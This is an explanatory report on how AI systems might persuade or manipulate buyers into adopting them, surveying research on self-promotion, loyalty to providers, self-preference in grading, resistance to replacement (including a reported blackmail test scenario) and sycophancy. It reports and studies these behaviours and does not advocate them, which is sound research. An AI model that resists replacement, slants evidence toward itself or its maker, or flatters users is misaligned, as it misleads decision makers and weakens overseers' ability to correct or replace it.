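# How AI systems can persuade or manipulate people into choosing them over rival systems

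## What it means for an AI system to win a decision maker over

An adoption decision is a choice by a person or an institution to start using an AI system, keep it or replace it with another. These systems are mostly large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. The company that makes or sells a system is its provider, and the trained program that produces the answers is the model. A buyer can ask a model for advice about the adoption decision, and that model may be one of the products under comparison. It can win the decision by being the better product or by changing what the buyer believes about the products. Such influence on the buyer's beliefs may be honest or dishonest, planned or accidental.

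Suppose a hospital uses system A to draft discharge summaries, the letters that tell a family doctor what happened during a patient's stay. The hospital's procurement manager asks A to help compare itself with a new rival, system B. The manager first wants a list of criteria, and A proposes one with compatibility with the hospital's current records near the top and error rates near the bottom. A then looks for evidence, and its search terms determine which trials and customer reviews it finds. It condenses forty documents into two pages and recommends a system. If the hospital stays with A, it may later ask A to write the software that connects the system to patient records. That software may work well with A and badly with other systems, which would give A an advantage in the next comparison before it starts.

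Influence early in this sequence is hard to notice at the end. A manager who checks the recommendation against the summary will find that it follows, and one who checks the summary against the forty documents will find that it is accurate, even though the documents that favoured B were never among the forty. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, compares a model in this position to a choice architect, someone who shapes which options people see and how those options look.

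We can conclude little from the fact alone that A recommended itself. A may really be the better system, in which case advice to keep it is what the hospital needs. The hospital could also ask B the same question, and theorists have studied when competing advisers correct one another.

### Where the influence comes from

If A's two-page summary leaves out a trial in which B made fewer errors, the omission may be a mistake. But random mistakes should favour A and B about equally often, so a consistent bias towards A needs another explanation. There are three main possibilities.

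The provider may have instructed the model to promote something. Models receive standing instructions from their providers before each conversation, and users usually do not see them. The provider could use one to make A stress its own strengths whenever a customer mentions a competitor. An investigator would look for the instruction itself, or compare A's answers with and without it.

Alternatively, training or the market may have selected for persuasive behaviour that nobody wanted. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways training can do this. Models imitate human writing, which contains plenty of manipulation. Developers also train models on human feedback, which makes the kinds of answer that people rate highly more common. If raters mistake a confident tone for accuracy, the model will sound more confident without becoming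 more accurate. Market selection works similarly, with contract renewals in place of ratings. A provider that tries several versions of A and keeps the one whose customers renew most often may unknowingly choose the version that is best at talking customers out of leaving.

Carroll and colleagues define a system as having an incentive to do something if doing it raises the reward it receives in training. To find such incentives, an analyst can draw a diagram with arrows running from the system's actions, through whatever those actions affect, to the reward. If one of the paths runs through the manager's opinion of A, A has an incentive to change that opinion. If the reward depends only on whether A's discharge summaries match an answer key, there is no such path. A model may not act on an incentive, because the training was too short or the model too weak to discover the tactic. Evidence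 for selection therefore has to include the model's behaviour as well as the training set-up, ideally with a comparison of versions from before and after that training.

The remaining possibility is that the model itself pursues its continued use, working out what would keep it in service and acting accordingly. Under Carroll and colleagues' definition of intent, which makes no claim about minds, a system intends an effect if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Researchers could test whether the model adapts its behaviour to what would keep it in use. For example, they could tell A that a harsh verdict on A would lead the hospital to extend its contract, perhaps because the provider offers unhappy customers a long free upgrade. A model that praises itself out of habit would presumably keep doing so, while one that pursued continued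 use might turn self-critical. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats manipulation that helps AI systems evade human oversight as part of "loss of control", a family of hypothesised scenarios in which such systems operate outside anyone's control.

These explanations partly overlap. A tendency to pursue continued use would have come from training, and self-promotion that a provider notices and leaves alone falls somewhere between an accident and an instruction. The missing trial looks the same to the manager in every case, and one transcript will rarely show which explanation applies. It can still be possible to assign responsibility without settling that question. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) points out that one can attribute intention to an AI system based on its designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's aims or the system's foreseeable effects. On the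 last of these grounds, a provider might be held responsible for self-promotion it never asked for.

### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication. Some writers, such as Simon (2026) in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, use the word only for honest influence, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. Jones and Bergen use it for both honest and dishonest influence, and call the honest kind rational persuasion. The wider usage is more convenient for experiments, because a person or model told to change someone's mind will probably use both kinds.

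An AI system that argues honestly that it is better than a rival is using rational persuasion. If it states that it is one of the two products being compared, cites the trials on both sides and shows how it weighed them, the decision maker has the information needed to disagree. The system's stake in the result is a good reason to check its argument, but does not make the argument manipulative.

Deception is causing someone to hold a false belief. Accounts of deception between people usually add that the deceiver must intend this, but intent is awkward to apply to a model, and many AI researchers drop that condition. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, describes systems that "induce false beliefs to secure self-beneficial outcomes". Jones and Bergen also drop the requirement that the system benefit, so a model's pointless inventions count as deception. They reserve the term "strategic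 deception" for a model that can produce true answers but selectively produces false ones where instructions or rewards favour them. True statements can also deceive. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who wants to keep another person off a plane talks about real recent crashes. Similarly, system A could correctly report that rival system B had an outage last March but leave out its own three outages.

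Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, instead of giving them reasons they can weigh. Philosophers have long disputed what besides deception counts as manipulation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) finds difficulties with every general definition they have proposed. For decisions about which AI system to adopt, the dispute is mostly over whether hidden intent, bypassed reasoning or harm makes influence manipulative.

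The best-known view defines manipulation by concealment. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, describe online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how people decide. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, asks what has to stay hidden: the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or how the message came about. The answer matters in the hospital because the manager knows that A is giving advice, but may not know that A's provider told it to hold on to customers. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) focuses on that kind of gap, between a stated intent to help or inform and a hidden intent to sell more, retain the user or steer them towards some outcome.

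A test of hidden intent detects an A that follows secret instructions. It works less well when A's bias came from training, because there may be no intent to hide. It also misses open pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teenager who nags for a new phone, which people call manipulation even though the aim is obvious. A would be doing something similar if it ended every reply with a warning that the hospital would lose patient data by switching.

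The rival view is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. Read literally, this covers things like subliminal advertising as people popularly imagine it, but nothing that A does, since the manager reads, thinks and then decides. Read loosely, it covers every influence other than argument, so A's courteous tone would be manipulative, and so would dressing up for a job interview. Several philosophers have therefore settled on a definition in between, that manipulation is influence that makes a person's reasoning worse. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. Attention falls short, for instance, when it dwells on what is less relevant to the choice. A's list of criteria directs the manager's attention this way, because it ranks record formats above errors in patients'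 letters, even if the manager reasons faultlessly from it.

Accounts of manipulation differ on whether A manipulates if nobody meant the list to have this effect. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) counts this as manipulation, since its definition does not require the model to have any intent. Klenk's own proposal also does so in many cases. He takes manipulation to be influence by someone who disregards whether the method reveals any reasons to the other person. A version of A that survived only because it raised renewals seems to fit, since the process kept it regardless of whether good arguments raised them. Other philosophers hold that manipulation requires intent and that the influence of a system like this only resembles it.

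Harm is the most important test in law. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. If A misleads the manager but is in fact the better system, the hospital loses nothing, and A passes a test based on harm. Few philosophers would accept that result, because people can object to manipulation that benefits them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, addresses this problem by separating harm in the process, which manipulation always causes, from harm in the outcome, which it may not cause. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) focuses instead on who gains, describing non-transparent influence that subverts rational deliberation and could reasonably be expected to favour the AI, its designers or a third party. That description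 would cover A's conduct even when the hospital benefits, since the provider keeps the contract.

The reasoning test is probably the most useful of these for adoption decisions, because an outsider can apply it without knowing what the provider wanted or whether B would have served patients better. The outsider can compare A's summary with the evidence and see whether it left the manager with worse grounds for choosing.

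The connecting software from the end of the hospital's story fits none of the tests well. It makes a later move to B expensive, which changes the hospital's options without changing anyone's mind. The political scientist William Riker described tactics of this kind in politics as "structuring the world so you can win", and philosophers disagree about whether they count as manipulation. Experiments that measure only people's opinions will not detect these tactics.

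### How experiments measure influence

A researcher could test whether talking to A changes what managers choose by recruiting several hundred of them, giving them all the same hospital case, and randomly assigning each one to discuss it with A or join a control group. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in experience, budget and prior opinion. If the groups then differ by more than chance would produce, the conversation caused the difference.

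The meaning of an experiment's result depends on what the control group does. Its members might do nothing, talk with a model about something unrelated, talk with a neutral model about the same choice, or read a static text. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards that leaned towards one option, so their comparison isolates what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. For an adoption decision, the most informative control would be advice on the same case from a model with no stake in the outcome.

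Researchers commonly ask people for their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Suppose 0 means certainty that B is better and 100 means certainty that A is better. The managers who talk to A and the control group both start at an average of 50, and they finish at 62 and 53 respectively. The effect is (62 − 50) − (53 − 50) = 9 points. Subtracting the control group's change removes changes that would have happened anyway, for example because people firm up their views when asked twice.

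Researchers often report shifts in average opinion in percentage points, the unit they also use for differences between two percentages. If 48% of the control group and 57% of the other group choose A, the difference is 9 percentage points. A 9-point shift in average opinion is different, because it could happen when managers who already preferred A come to prefer it more strongly, without anyone changing their choice. Some studies report odds ratios instead. For the 48% and 57% above, the odds of choosing A are 48 to 52 in the control group and 57 to 43 in the other, a ratio of about 1.44, although only about 19% more people chose A.

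Answering a question on a scale also takes little effort or commitment. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) borrow a distinction from older research on persuasion between an opinion, the answer someone usually gives to a question, and an attitude, the person's inclination to approach or avoid a thing. They regard changes in attitude as more dangerous because attitudes are closer to what people do. Experimenters try to measure behaviour by asking participants to sign a petition, for instance, or give up part of their payment. They may also return weeks later to see whether the change has lasted. A hospital that signs a three-year contract, after a committee has met and lawyers have read the terms, has made a much larger commitment than participants make in these experiments.

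Akbulut and colleagues distinguish a model's propensity, which is how often it uses manipulative tactics, from its efficacy, which is its success in changing beliefs or behaviour. To measure propensity, researchers list tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, and count the share of replies that contain at least one. A second model often does the counting. Propensity and efficacy need to be measured separately because a clumsy attempt to frighten the manager may fail, and a large shift towards A may come entirely from sound arguments. To test whether the influence did damage, an experimenter can write the case so that B is clearly the better choice, then count how many managers still choose A.

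The model's instructions also matter, because they determine which source of influence the experiment tests. If the experimenters tell A to win the manager over, they learn what a provider could achieve by giving that order. To find out whether training alone has biased A in its own favour, they need a condition in which A is given no goal beyond helping with the comparison.

Trials with people are slow and expensive, but researchers have cheaper methods. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), a talk on work at the UK's AI Security Institute, lists four: tests of whether a model refuses requests to manipulate people, automated conversations with simulated users, attempts by experts to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring of chat logs after release. Automated tests are easy to repeat with each new model, but they mostly examine the model's side of the exchange.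 How much an argument persuades someone also depends on who that person is, what they believed beforehand, how long the exchange lasts and where it takes place, so Gausen regards randomised trials with people as the gold standard.

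## Whether models favour themselves and their makers

The simplest way to test whether a model promotes itself is to ask it to compare AI models. *DarkBench* (2025), a collection of prompts for detecting manipulative design in chatbots, includes questions such as which single AI model is the most advanced. A model that names itself may be right, so an experimenter needs an independent estimate of how it ranks before calling the answer biased.

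*Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (Dubash and Friedler, 2026) took that estimate from benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. The researchers asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank competing products for coding, mathematics, scientific reasoning, general knowledge and operational work. If a model ranked its own company's product first when the relevant benchmarks put it second, the extra place counted as bias. On average, the models ranked their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than the benchmarks justified. Models from all three companies showed this bias, and it was strongest in OpenAI's.

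A model would produce that average if it moved its own product up one place in one in five rankings and otherwise followed the benchmarks. This would hardly matter to a hospital that tries every product on a shortlist of five, but it would matter more to a buyer who takes the top product without trying the others.

Benchmarks are an imperfect baseline, though. They leave out price, reliability and fit with the buyer's other software, so ranking a product above its benchmark position may be justified. Some scores are too high because the test questions were in the scored model's training data. The ranking model also has little information about products released after its training ended, and may rank a rival's old version while the benchmark table lists the new one. Problems like these could explain part of an effect as small as 0.2 positions, or hide a larger bias.

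Experimenters can avoid most of these problems by asking the same question twice and changing only the company's name, or by comparing how different companies' models discuss the same company. They can then check whether the answer changes when it shouldn't, without needing to know the right answer.

### Advice that affects the provider

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, with questions such as whether the article was correct or how it reflected on the company. Other models scored how favourable each answer was. The analysis subtracts the general tendencies of each model and each story, so a model does not count as loyal for being mild about every company or for playing down a story that every model plays down. The result is a partiality score from −1 to 1, where 1 would mean that a model was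 always entirely favourable to its own company and entirely unfavourable to the others.

Models from xAI scored 0.148, DeepSeek's 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no detectable partiality. The results barely changed after adjusting for any tendency to distrust stories that broke after a model's training ended. The scores are low, although no usable product could score near 1.

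Some of the answers directly address whether to use a company's products. In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 was given a blog post about a customer who had waited over a month for Anthropic to resolve a billing problem, and was asked how to deal with the company. It recommended keeping the subscription. Finke and Casper chose this as an extreme example, and the advice may well be sound. Nobody could identify the bias from that answer alone, because it appears only in the average over many stories and companies.

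*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' answers changed when only the name of the company in the prompt changed. In one test, a user who is thinking of investing in an AI company asks how likely the "AI bubble" is to burst within five years. Anthropic's Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such difference, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly more pessimistic when the company was Google. Some difference would be legitimate if the models treated the question as partly about the named company, which they may have done. That justification is weaker in a second test, where the question is whether *any* company will reach human-level AI with language models, and one company appears only as a tag in a quoted tweet. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still gave answers that favoured Anthropic.

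A third test shows how the bias can affect an answer that makes no recommendation. The user has an interesting job at one AI company and a better-paid but duller offer from another, and asks only for relevant research papers with two-sentence summaries. One paper that often comes up argues that employees can reshape a dull role into a more meaningful one, which is a reason to take the offer. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper also favoured leaving more when the offer came from Anthropic, with an average score of 60 against 53 on a scale where 100 means that the summary definitely argues for leaving. Something similar happened with the hospital's forty documents, where the selection had favoured A before anyone read the summary.

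Models seldom warned the user about any of this. Most mentioned a possible bias in under 1% of the job answers. Claude Fable 5 was the exception and mentioned a conflict of interest in about 55% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic. In the investment test, Claude models often acknowledged such a conflict in their reasoning but did not indicate whether it had changed the estimate. Such a warning gives the user a reason to be cautious but doesn't show how much to adjust the estimate.

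### Grading and choosing the grader

A hospital might instead run a trial and have a model grade the discharge summaries that A and B produce. Betley and colleagues tested coding agents in a similar role by giving each one a file of questions with four candidate answers. One model had written all the answers, but the file attributed them at random to different models, so a fair grader would choose each label 25% of the time. On a set of mathematical proofs, Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, chose answers labelled as Claude Opus 3's 37% of the time and those labelled as GPT-4o's 26% of the time. OpenAI's agent, Codex, favoured the GPT-4o label over the Claude Opus 3 label on general questions but not on proofs. Both agents also favoured the labels of more capable models, which looks more like a shortcut for judging quality than loyalty to their makers. Telling the agents to load only the questions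 and answers removed the bias in both.

Other tests of labels have found little or no favouritism. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) swapped the model names on plans for defending computer networks and found that, on average, a model's score for a plan did not change when the plan carried its own name. *The Quiet Bundling*, a report on experiments with coding agents, found no meaningful favouritism when Claude and Codex graded short programs whose stated authors were assigned at random. Anthropic also tests whether its models give higher ratings to transcripts they believe Claude wrote. For Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, the difference was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, according to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic published with Mythos Preview. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 showed clearer favouritism.

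The agents in *The Quiet Bundling* were much less even-handed when they chose the grader. The experimenters asked them to design evaluation systems for tasks such as certifying elections and reviewing patents, and to appoint a model as final judge. When they were given no list of candidates, both agents almost always appointed their own model. A hospital may therefore have more reason to worry if it asks A to organise the trial than if it asks A only to mark the results.

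The three providers that appear in most of these studies come out differently from one test to the next:

| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking products against benchmarks (Dubash and Friedler) | Favours own, most strongly | Favours own | Favours own |
| Discussing bad news (Finke and Casper) | Favours own slightly | Favours own slightly | No detectable bias |
| Forecasting for an investor (Betley and colleagues) | No bias | Favours own | Slightly against own |
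| Finding research for a job decision (Betley and colleagues) | No bias | Favours own | Slightly against own |
| Choosing between labelled answers (Betley and colleagues) | Favours own on one of two question sets | Favours own on both | Not tested |

OpenAI's models look most biased when the question is openly about products and nearly neutral when the company comes up in passing. The studies used different versions of the models, which may explain some of this difference. Betley and colleagues also developed their tests mainly on Claude, so they were more likely to find faults in Claude than in other models. Still, a buyer cannot safely assume that a model that is neutral on one kind of question will be neutral on another. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) found that when writing software, models from several providers build in their own company's services more often than unaffiliated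 models do.

Hiding the labels does not help if a model prefers its own style of writing. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that models consistently preferred résumés they had written themselves to human-written ones. The results were mixed when the competing résumé came from another model. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined data from earlier experiments on how models choose between texts and found no detectable preference for a model's own work. Models seem to favour machine-written prose in general, which would give one model little advantage over another but might give either an advantage over a human writer.

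### Favouring AI as a field

People may also be deciding whether to use AI at all. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for their top five options in investment, study, careers and start-up ideas, without mentioning AI. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. It was in nearly every list on study and start-ups, 61% of those on careers and 41% of those on investment.

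Those figures do not establish a bias, because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear. The prompts also asked for the best or most promising options at present, which makes models more likely to recommend AI. Trabelsi and colleagues therefore tested the models on pay, which can be checked against official US wage records. From those records, they matched 1,002 AI-related jobs with the same number of other jobs in the same occupations, states and industries. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others. Changing only the job title, from an ordinary one to an AI-related one, raised the estimate by about 10%, but the AI jobs in those pairs actually paid only 2.7% more.

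A bias towards technology in general might explain the salary result, so the last experiment compared AI degree programmes with neighbouring ones such as computer science and cybersecurity. The models estimated how many degrees and other credentials each programme awarded, and overestimated the figure by about 28% more for AI programmes. All 11 models favoured AI in both the salary and the degree experiments. Neither experiment tested advice on whether an organisation should buy an AI system, but a model that overrates AI jobs and courses may also overrate what a hospital would gain by automating its letters.

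### Changing the model's identity

The system prompt, a provider's standing instructions to a model, often includes the model's name. Software developers who use the same model through an application programming interface (API) may leave these instructions out. Without them, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash could not correctly identify themselves, so experimenters could assign them a true or a false identity.

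In the basic word-association test, the experimenters gave a model a list of words such as "wonderful" and "failure" and asked it to write either "GPT" or "Gemini" after each. In the chat product, GPT-4o typically gave itself all the good words and its rival all the bad ones. The preference disappeared in the API, where the model had no identity, and came back when a single line in the system prompt gave it one. If that line named a competitor, the model favoured the competitor. The effect extended to the companies. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google in 98% of its word choices when its identity was ChatGPT, but in only 10% when its identity was the competing model.

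To test whether these word associations carried over into advice, the experimenters also posed as managers with decisions to make. In one case, a hospital was considering a medical chatbot that ran on one model, while a competing product ran on another. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated the safety of a GPT-powered chatbot at 4.77 on a seven-point scale and a Gemini-powered one at 4.61. When told it was Gemini, it rated them at 4.57 and 5.12. Gemini 2.0 Flash was less consistent, and under its real name it rated a Claude-powered chatbot slightly safer than a Gemini-powered one. Across questions about the chatbot, security software and a job candidate who had praised one of the models, the two models significantly favoured the option that matched their assigned identity in 20 of 24 comparisons. Telling them to be neutral and unbiased made almost no difference.

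Of these experiments, the hospital case is closest to the adoption decision in this report's running example. But most of the differences are less than a point, and both models are well behind current ones.

### Models facing replacement

A model that advises on its own replacement has a stake in the outcome. Tests of this situation became widely known in May 2025, when Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had placed the model in a fictional company whose emails revealed that a new system would soon replace it, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In scenarios built to leave it almost no other option, the model often threatened to expose the affair. When it had more choices, it preferred milder methods, such as emailing pleas to the decision-makers. The pleas are probably more relevant to ordinary adoption decisions than the blackmail. A system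 will mostly influence its own future through people, such as users who protest, as many did when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, or a manager who asks it for advice.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested that advice directly. They gave 23 models 1,000 invented upgrade decisions, each with benchmark scores for a deployed system and a candidate to replace it. The candidate was always better on average, by up to five percentage points. Each model made every decision twice, once as the deployed system and once as the candidate. A model could reasonably advise against switching for a small improvement, but its advice should then have been the same in both roles.

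The self-preservation rate is the share of decisions in which a model recommends keeping the old system when it is cast as the old system and replacing it when it is cast as the new one. A model that flipped a coin each time would score 25% and would vote against itself in both roles just as often. Voting against itself in both roles was extremely rare among the models tested. Thirteen of the 23 models had rates above 40%. The highest was 77.7%, for a version of xAI's Grok 4 Fast, and the lowest was 3.5%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When biased models were cast as the old system, they brought up switching costs and operational risks that the scenario had not mentioned. When cast as the new one, they dismissed the same costs and described a small gain as a critical advantage.

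Some of the deployed system's reluctance to be replaced may be sensible. When Migliarini and colleagues asked models to judge the same decisions as outsiders, the models often kept the old system if the improvement was small, but switched to the candidate as the gap grew. Across all the decisions, models' choices as candidates matched their choices as outsiders fairly well, but the most biased models chose differently when they were the deployed system. So most of the inconsistency seems to come from resisting replacement. The inconsistency persisted in a variant where the deployed system was a known security risk.

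The rate also depended on how the prompt described the successor. One Qwen model started at 77%. Mentioning that a competitor would answer the same question raised its rate by about 5 percentage points, and calling the new system a fine-tuned version of the old one lowered it by about 9. The rate fell to 48% when the prompt told the model to put the company's interests first, and was still 32% when the prompt told it to accept replacement. The version of this model that reasons at length before answering started much lower, at 33%.

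Migliarini and colleagues then used real products and their published benchmark results. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although Claude had the stronger results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, agreed to replacement by nearly any rival, including some with worse scores than its own. Its very low self-preservation rate may therefore reflect excessive deference more than a careful reading of the evidence. A hospital that followed such advice could also lose money by paying to migrate to a worse system.

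### What could explain the bias

The identity experiments provide the clearest evidence about causes, because they changed one line of the system prompt and left the model alone. When the experimenters told GPT-4o that it was Gemini, its preference shifted from GPT to Gemini. It should have kept favouring GPT if the preference came only from praise for GPT in its training text. A made-up model with a made-up parent company produced the same effect. The two models also matched "me" with good words when they had no name. Training had apparently given them a general association between themselves and good things, and the system prompt determined which product benefited.

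Training text still matters, since both models tended to rate the chief executive of Google above the less famous head of Anthropic, whatever identity they had. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that the bias towards the field of AI comes partly from public enthusiasm about AI, prompts that describe models as AI assistants, and training that rewards agreeable answers. Their experiments measure the combined effect of these influences and cannot separate them.

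The product around a model can also have a large effect. In *The Quiet Bundling*, Claude Opus 4.6 chose itself as judge 92% of the time inside Claude Code, even when the prompt recommended a competitor. Through the API, without Claude Code's built-in instructions, it did so 7% of the time. Those instructions include a name and other content, such as descriptions of tools for working with Anthropic's own services, and the experiment does not show which part caused the difference. Anthropic wrote the instructions, so it could change the behaviour without retraining the model.

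It is much harder to tell whether a provider wanted the bias. Finke and Casper point out that Anthropic, in its published principles, asks Claude to be quite cautious about causing reputational and other harm to Anthropic through its own actions, which might make Claude protective of the company. But OpenAI's published rules forbid its models to steer users towards their own agenda, and OpenAI's models were biased too. The identity experiments count somewhat against deliberate tuning in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, since a provider that had trained a model to promote its brand would presumably want the model to keep doing so under a different name. Whether newer models were deliberately tuned is an open question, and outsiders would probably need training records to answer it.

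The evidence for a goal of continued use is weaker than the replacement tests might suggest. A model with such a goal would favour itself in both roles, but so would a model that was only playing the role it was given in the prompt. Gemini's willingness to be replaced by a newer Gemini looks more like a preference for its product family, and Migliarini and colleagues cannot tell whether that preference comes from training text or deliberate tuning. The goal also does not easily explain Claude's career advice, since one more engineer at Anthropic would do little to keep Claude in use. None of these experiments gave a model a reason to criticise itself, unlike the case where a harsh verdict on itself would extend A's contract.

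## How an AI system gains credibility

A hospital that uses system A to write its discharge summaries cannot fully judge their quality even after receiving them. A summary that leaves out a drug allergy can read as smoothly as a complete one, and if the patient later falls ill, the family doctor may never trace the illness to the summary. Economists call products like this credence goods, because buyers have to take their quality largely on trust. Car repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples. Diners, by contrast, know whether a restaurant meal was good once they have eaten it.

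Sellers of credence goods, whose quality buyers have trouble verifying, can profit from the buyer's ignorance. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) reports an experiment on generative AI in such markets. It starts from a standard model in which self-interested experts provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. In that model, competition lowers the experts' prices but does not make the experts honest. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) applies the idea to the bills for language models, where customers also have trouble verifying the quantity they received.

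Buyers who cannot check an AI system's answer may judge it by the information presented with it. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers came with sources or an indication of the chatbot's confidence. These additions had a small effect on how participants saw the chatbot before they learned whether the answer was right.

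### Agreement

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear. A sycophantic model might praise a weak plan, abandon a correct answer when the user objects, or mention mainly points that support what the user already prefers.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Three experiments with 2,405 participants then varied whether an AI took the participant's side in a personal conflict. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat. Participants rated the sycophantic answers 9 to 15% higher in quality, their trust in the sycophantic model 6 to 9% higher, and their likelihood of returning to it with similar questions 13% higher. These differences are half a point to one point on scales of about seven points.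 When participants believed that an AI rather than a person had written the answer, they trusted it less, but it changed their view of the conflict just as much.

Cheng and colleagues compared the sycophantic AI only with one that told participants they were in the wrong, so part of the effect may be a dislike of criticism rather than a liking for flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic AI with one that challenged the user and one that set out several perspectives without taking sides. After short conversations with all three, 54.6% of 500 people chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. In a separate experiment, participants rated the sycophantic and neutral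 AIs about equally for practical advice and new perspectives. So people can prefer a sycophantic adviser without thinking that its advice is better.

People may not notice when an AI system is taking their side. In three experiments with 3,285 people, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* found that participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. In the 2025 preprint of their study, Cheng and colleagues report that participants praised the objectivity of the sycophantic and critical versions of the AI about equally often. A hospital manager who already leans towards system A could therefore mistake A's agreement for independent confirmation and dismiss rival system B's objection as a sales pitch.

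Two experiments suggest that making current models more agreeable would earn them little extra trust. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. On average, participants rated their trust in the default version at 4.26 out of 5, and in a version instructed to put accuracy before agreement at 3.73. They did not trust either of the two sycophantic versions significantly more than the default. In separate tests, a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version finished with the right answer 82% of the time, the default version 60% and the most sycophantic version 9%. Participants therefore trusted the default version more than one that was much harder to talk out of a correct answer. The accuracy instructions also changed the model's tone, so the accuracy-first version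 may have lost trust partly because of how it disagreed.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) observed 1,500 people making choices, such as how to invest or give to charity. A chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness on a five-point scale than the default version, and the share of participants who wanted the same chatbot again was 1.5 percentage points lower. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 raised that share by 5.6 percentage points, so in this experiment a better model did more than extra flattery to make people want the chatbot again. The default chatbot was also sycophantic, as were all 54 other models tested, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have settled near the level of sycophancy that users like. Trust in such a model need not be misplaced, since people who talked to the default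 chatbot made smaller errors on tasks with a right answer than people who decided alone.

An AI system that agrees with users can lose credibility if it also compliments them. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot that either adopted their view or stayed balanced. When the chatbot's tone was neutral, participants rated the agreeing version as more authentic than the balanced one (4.09 versus 3.71 on a seven-point scale). When it also paid compliments, they rated the agreeing version as less authentic (3.55 versus 4.03), which reduced their trust, and some compared it to a yes-man.

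An AI system also loses credibility when it makes obvious mistakes. *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), a study of 100 people, found that trust fell among users whose chatbot endorsed factual errors and rose among the others. But in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), most novices working on technical problems could not tell a sycophantic chatbot from an ordinary one, and they rated both highly. False agreement probably reduces trust only when users know enough to recognise it, and buyers of a credence good often do not.

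An AI system can keep users' trust without flattering them. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people trusted a balanced chatbot (5.49) at least as much as one that agreed with them (5.17), and both more than one that opposed them (4.56). Sycophancy is also an unreliable way for A to win a particular comparison, because if the manager leans towards B, a sycophantic A will give reasons to buy B. Sycophancy is more likely to help A by making staff want to keep using it.

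### Confidence, explanations and length

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. A model generates text by assigning probabilities to possible continuations, so researchers can measure how probable its answer is according to the model, but users see only the wording. The researchers showed people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the explanations that models wrote by default.

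In a second set of experiments, with about 180 of the study's 301 participants, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations at three lengths and three levels of expressed confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even when the answers were no more accurate. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the explanations sounded unsure whenever the model's internal probability was low. The models' usual explanations did not convey this information about their reliability.

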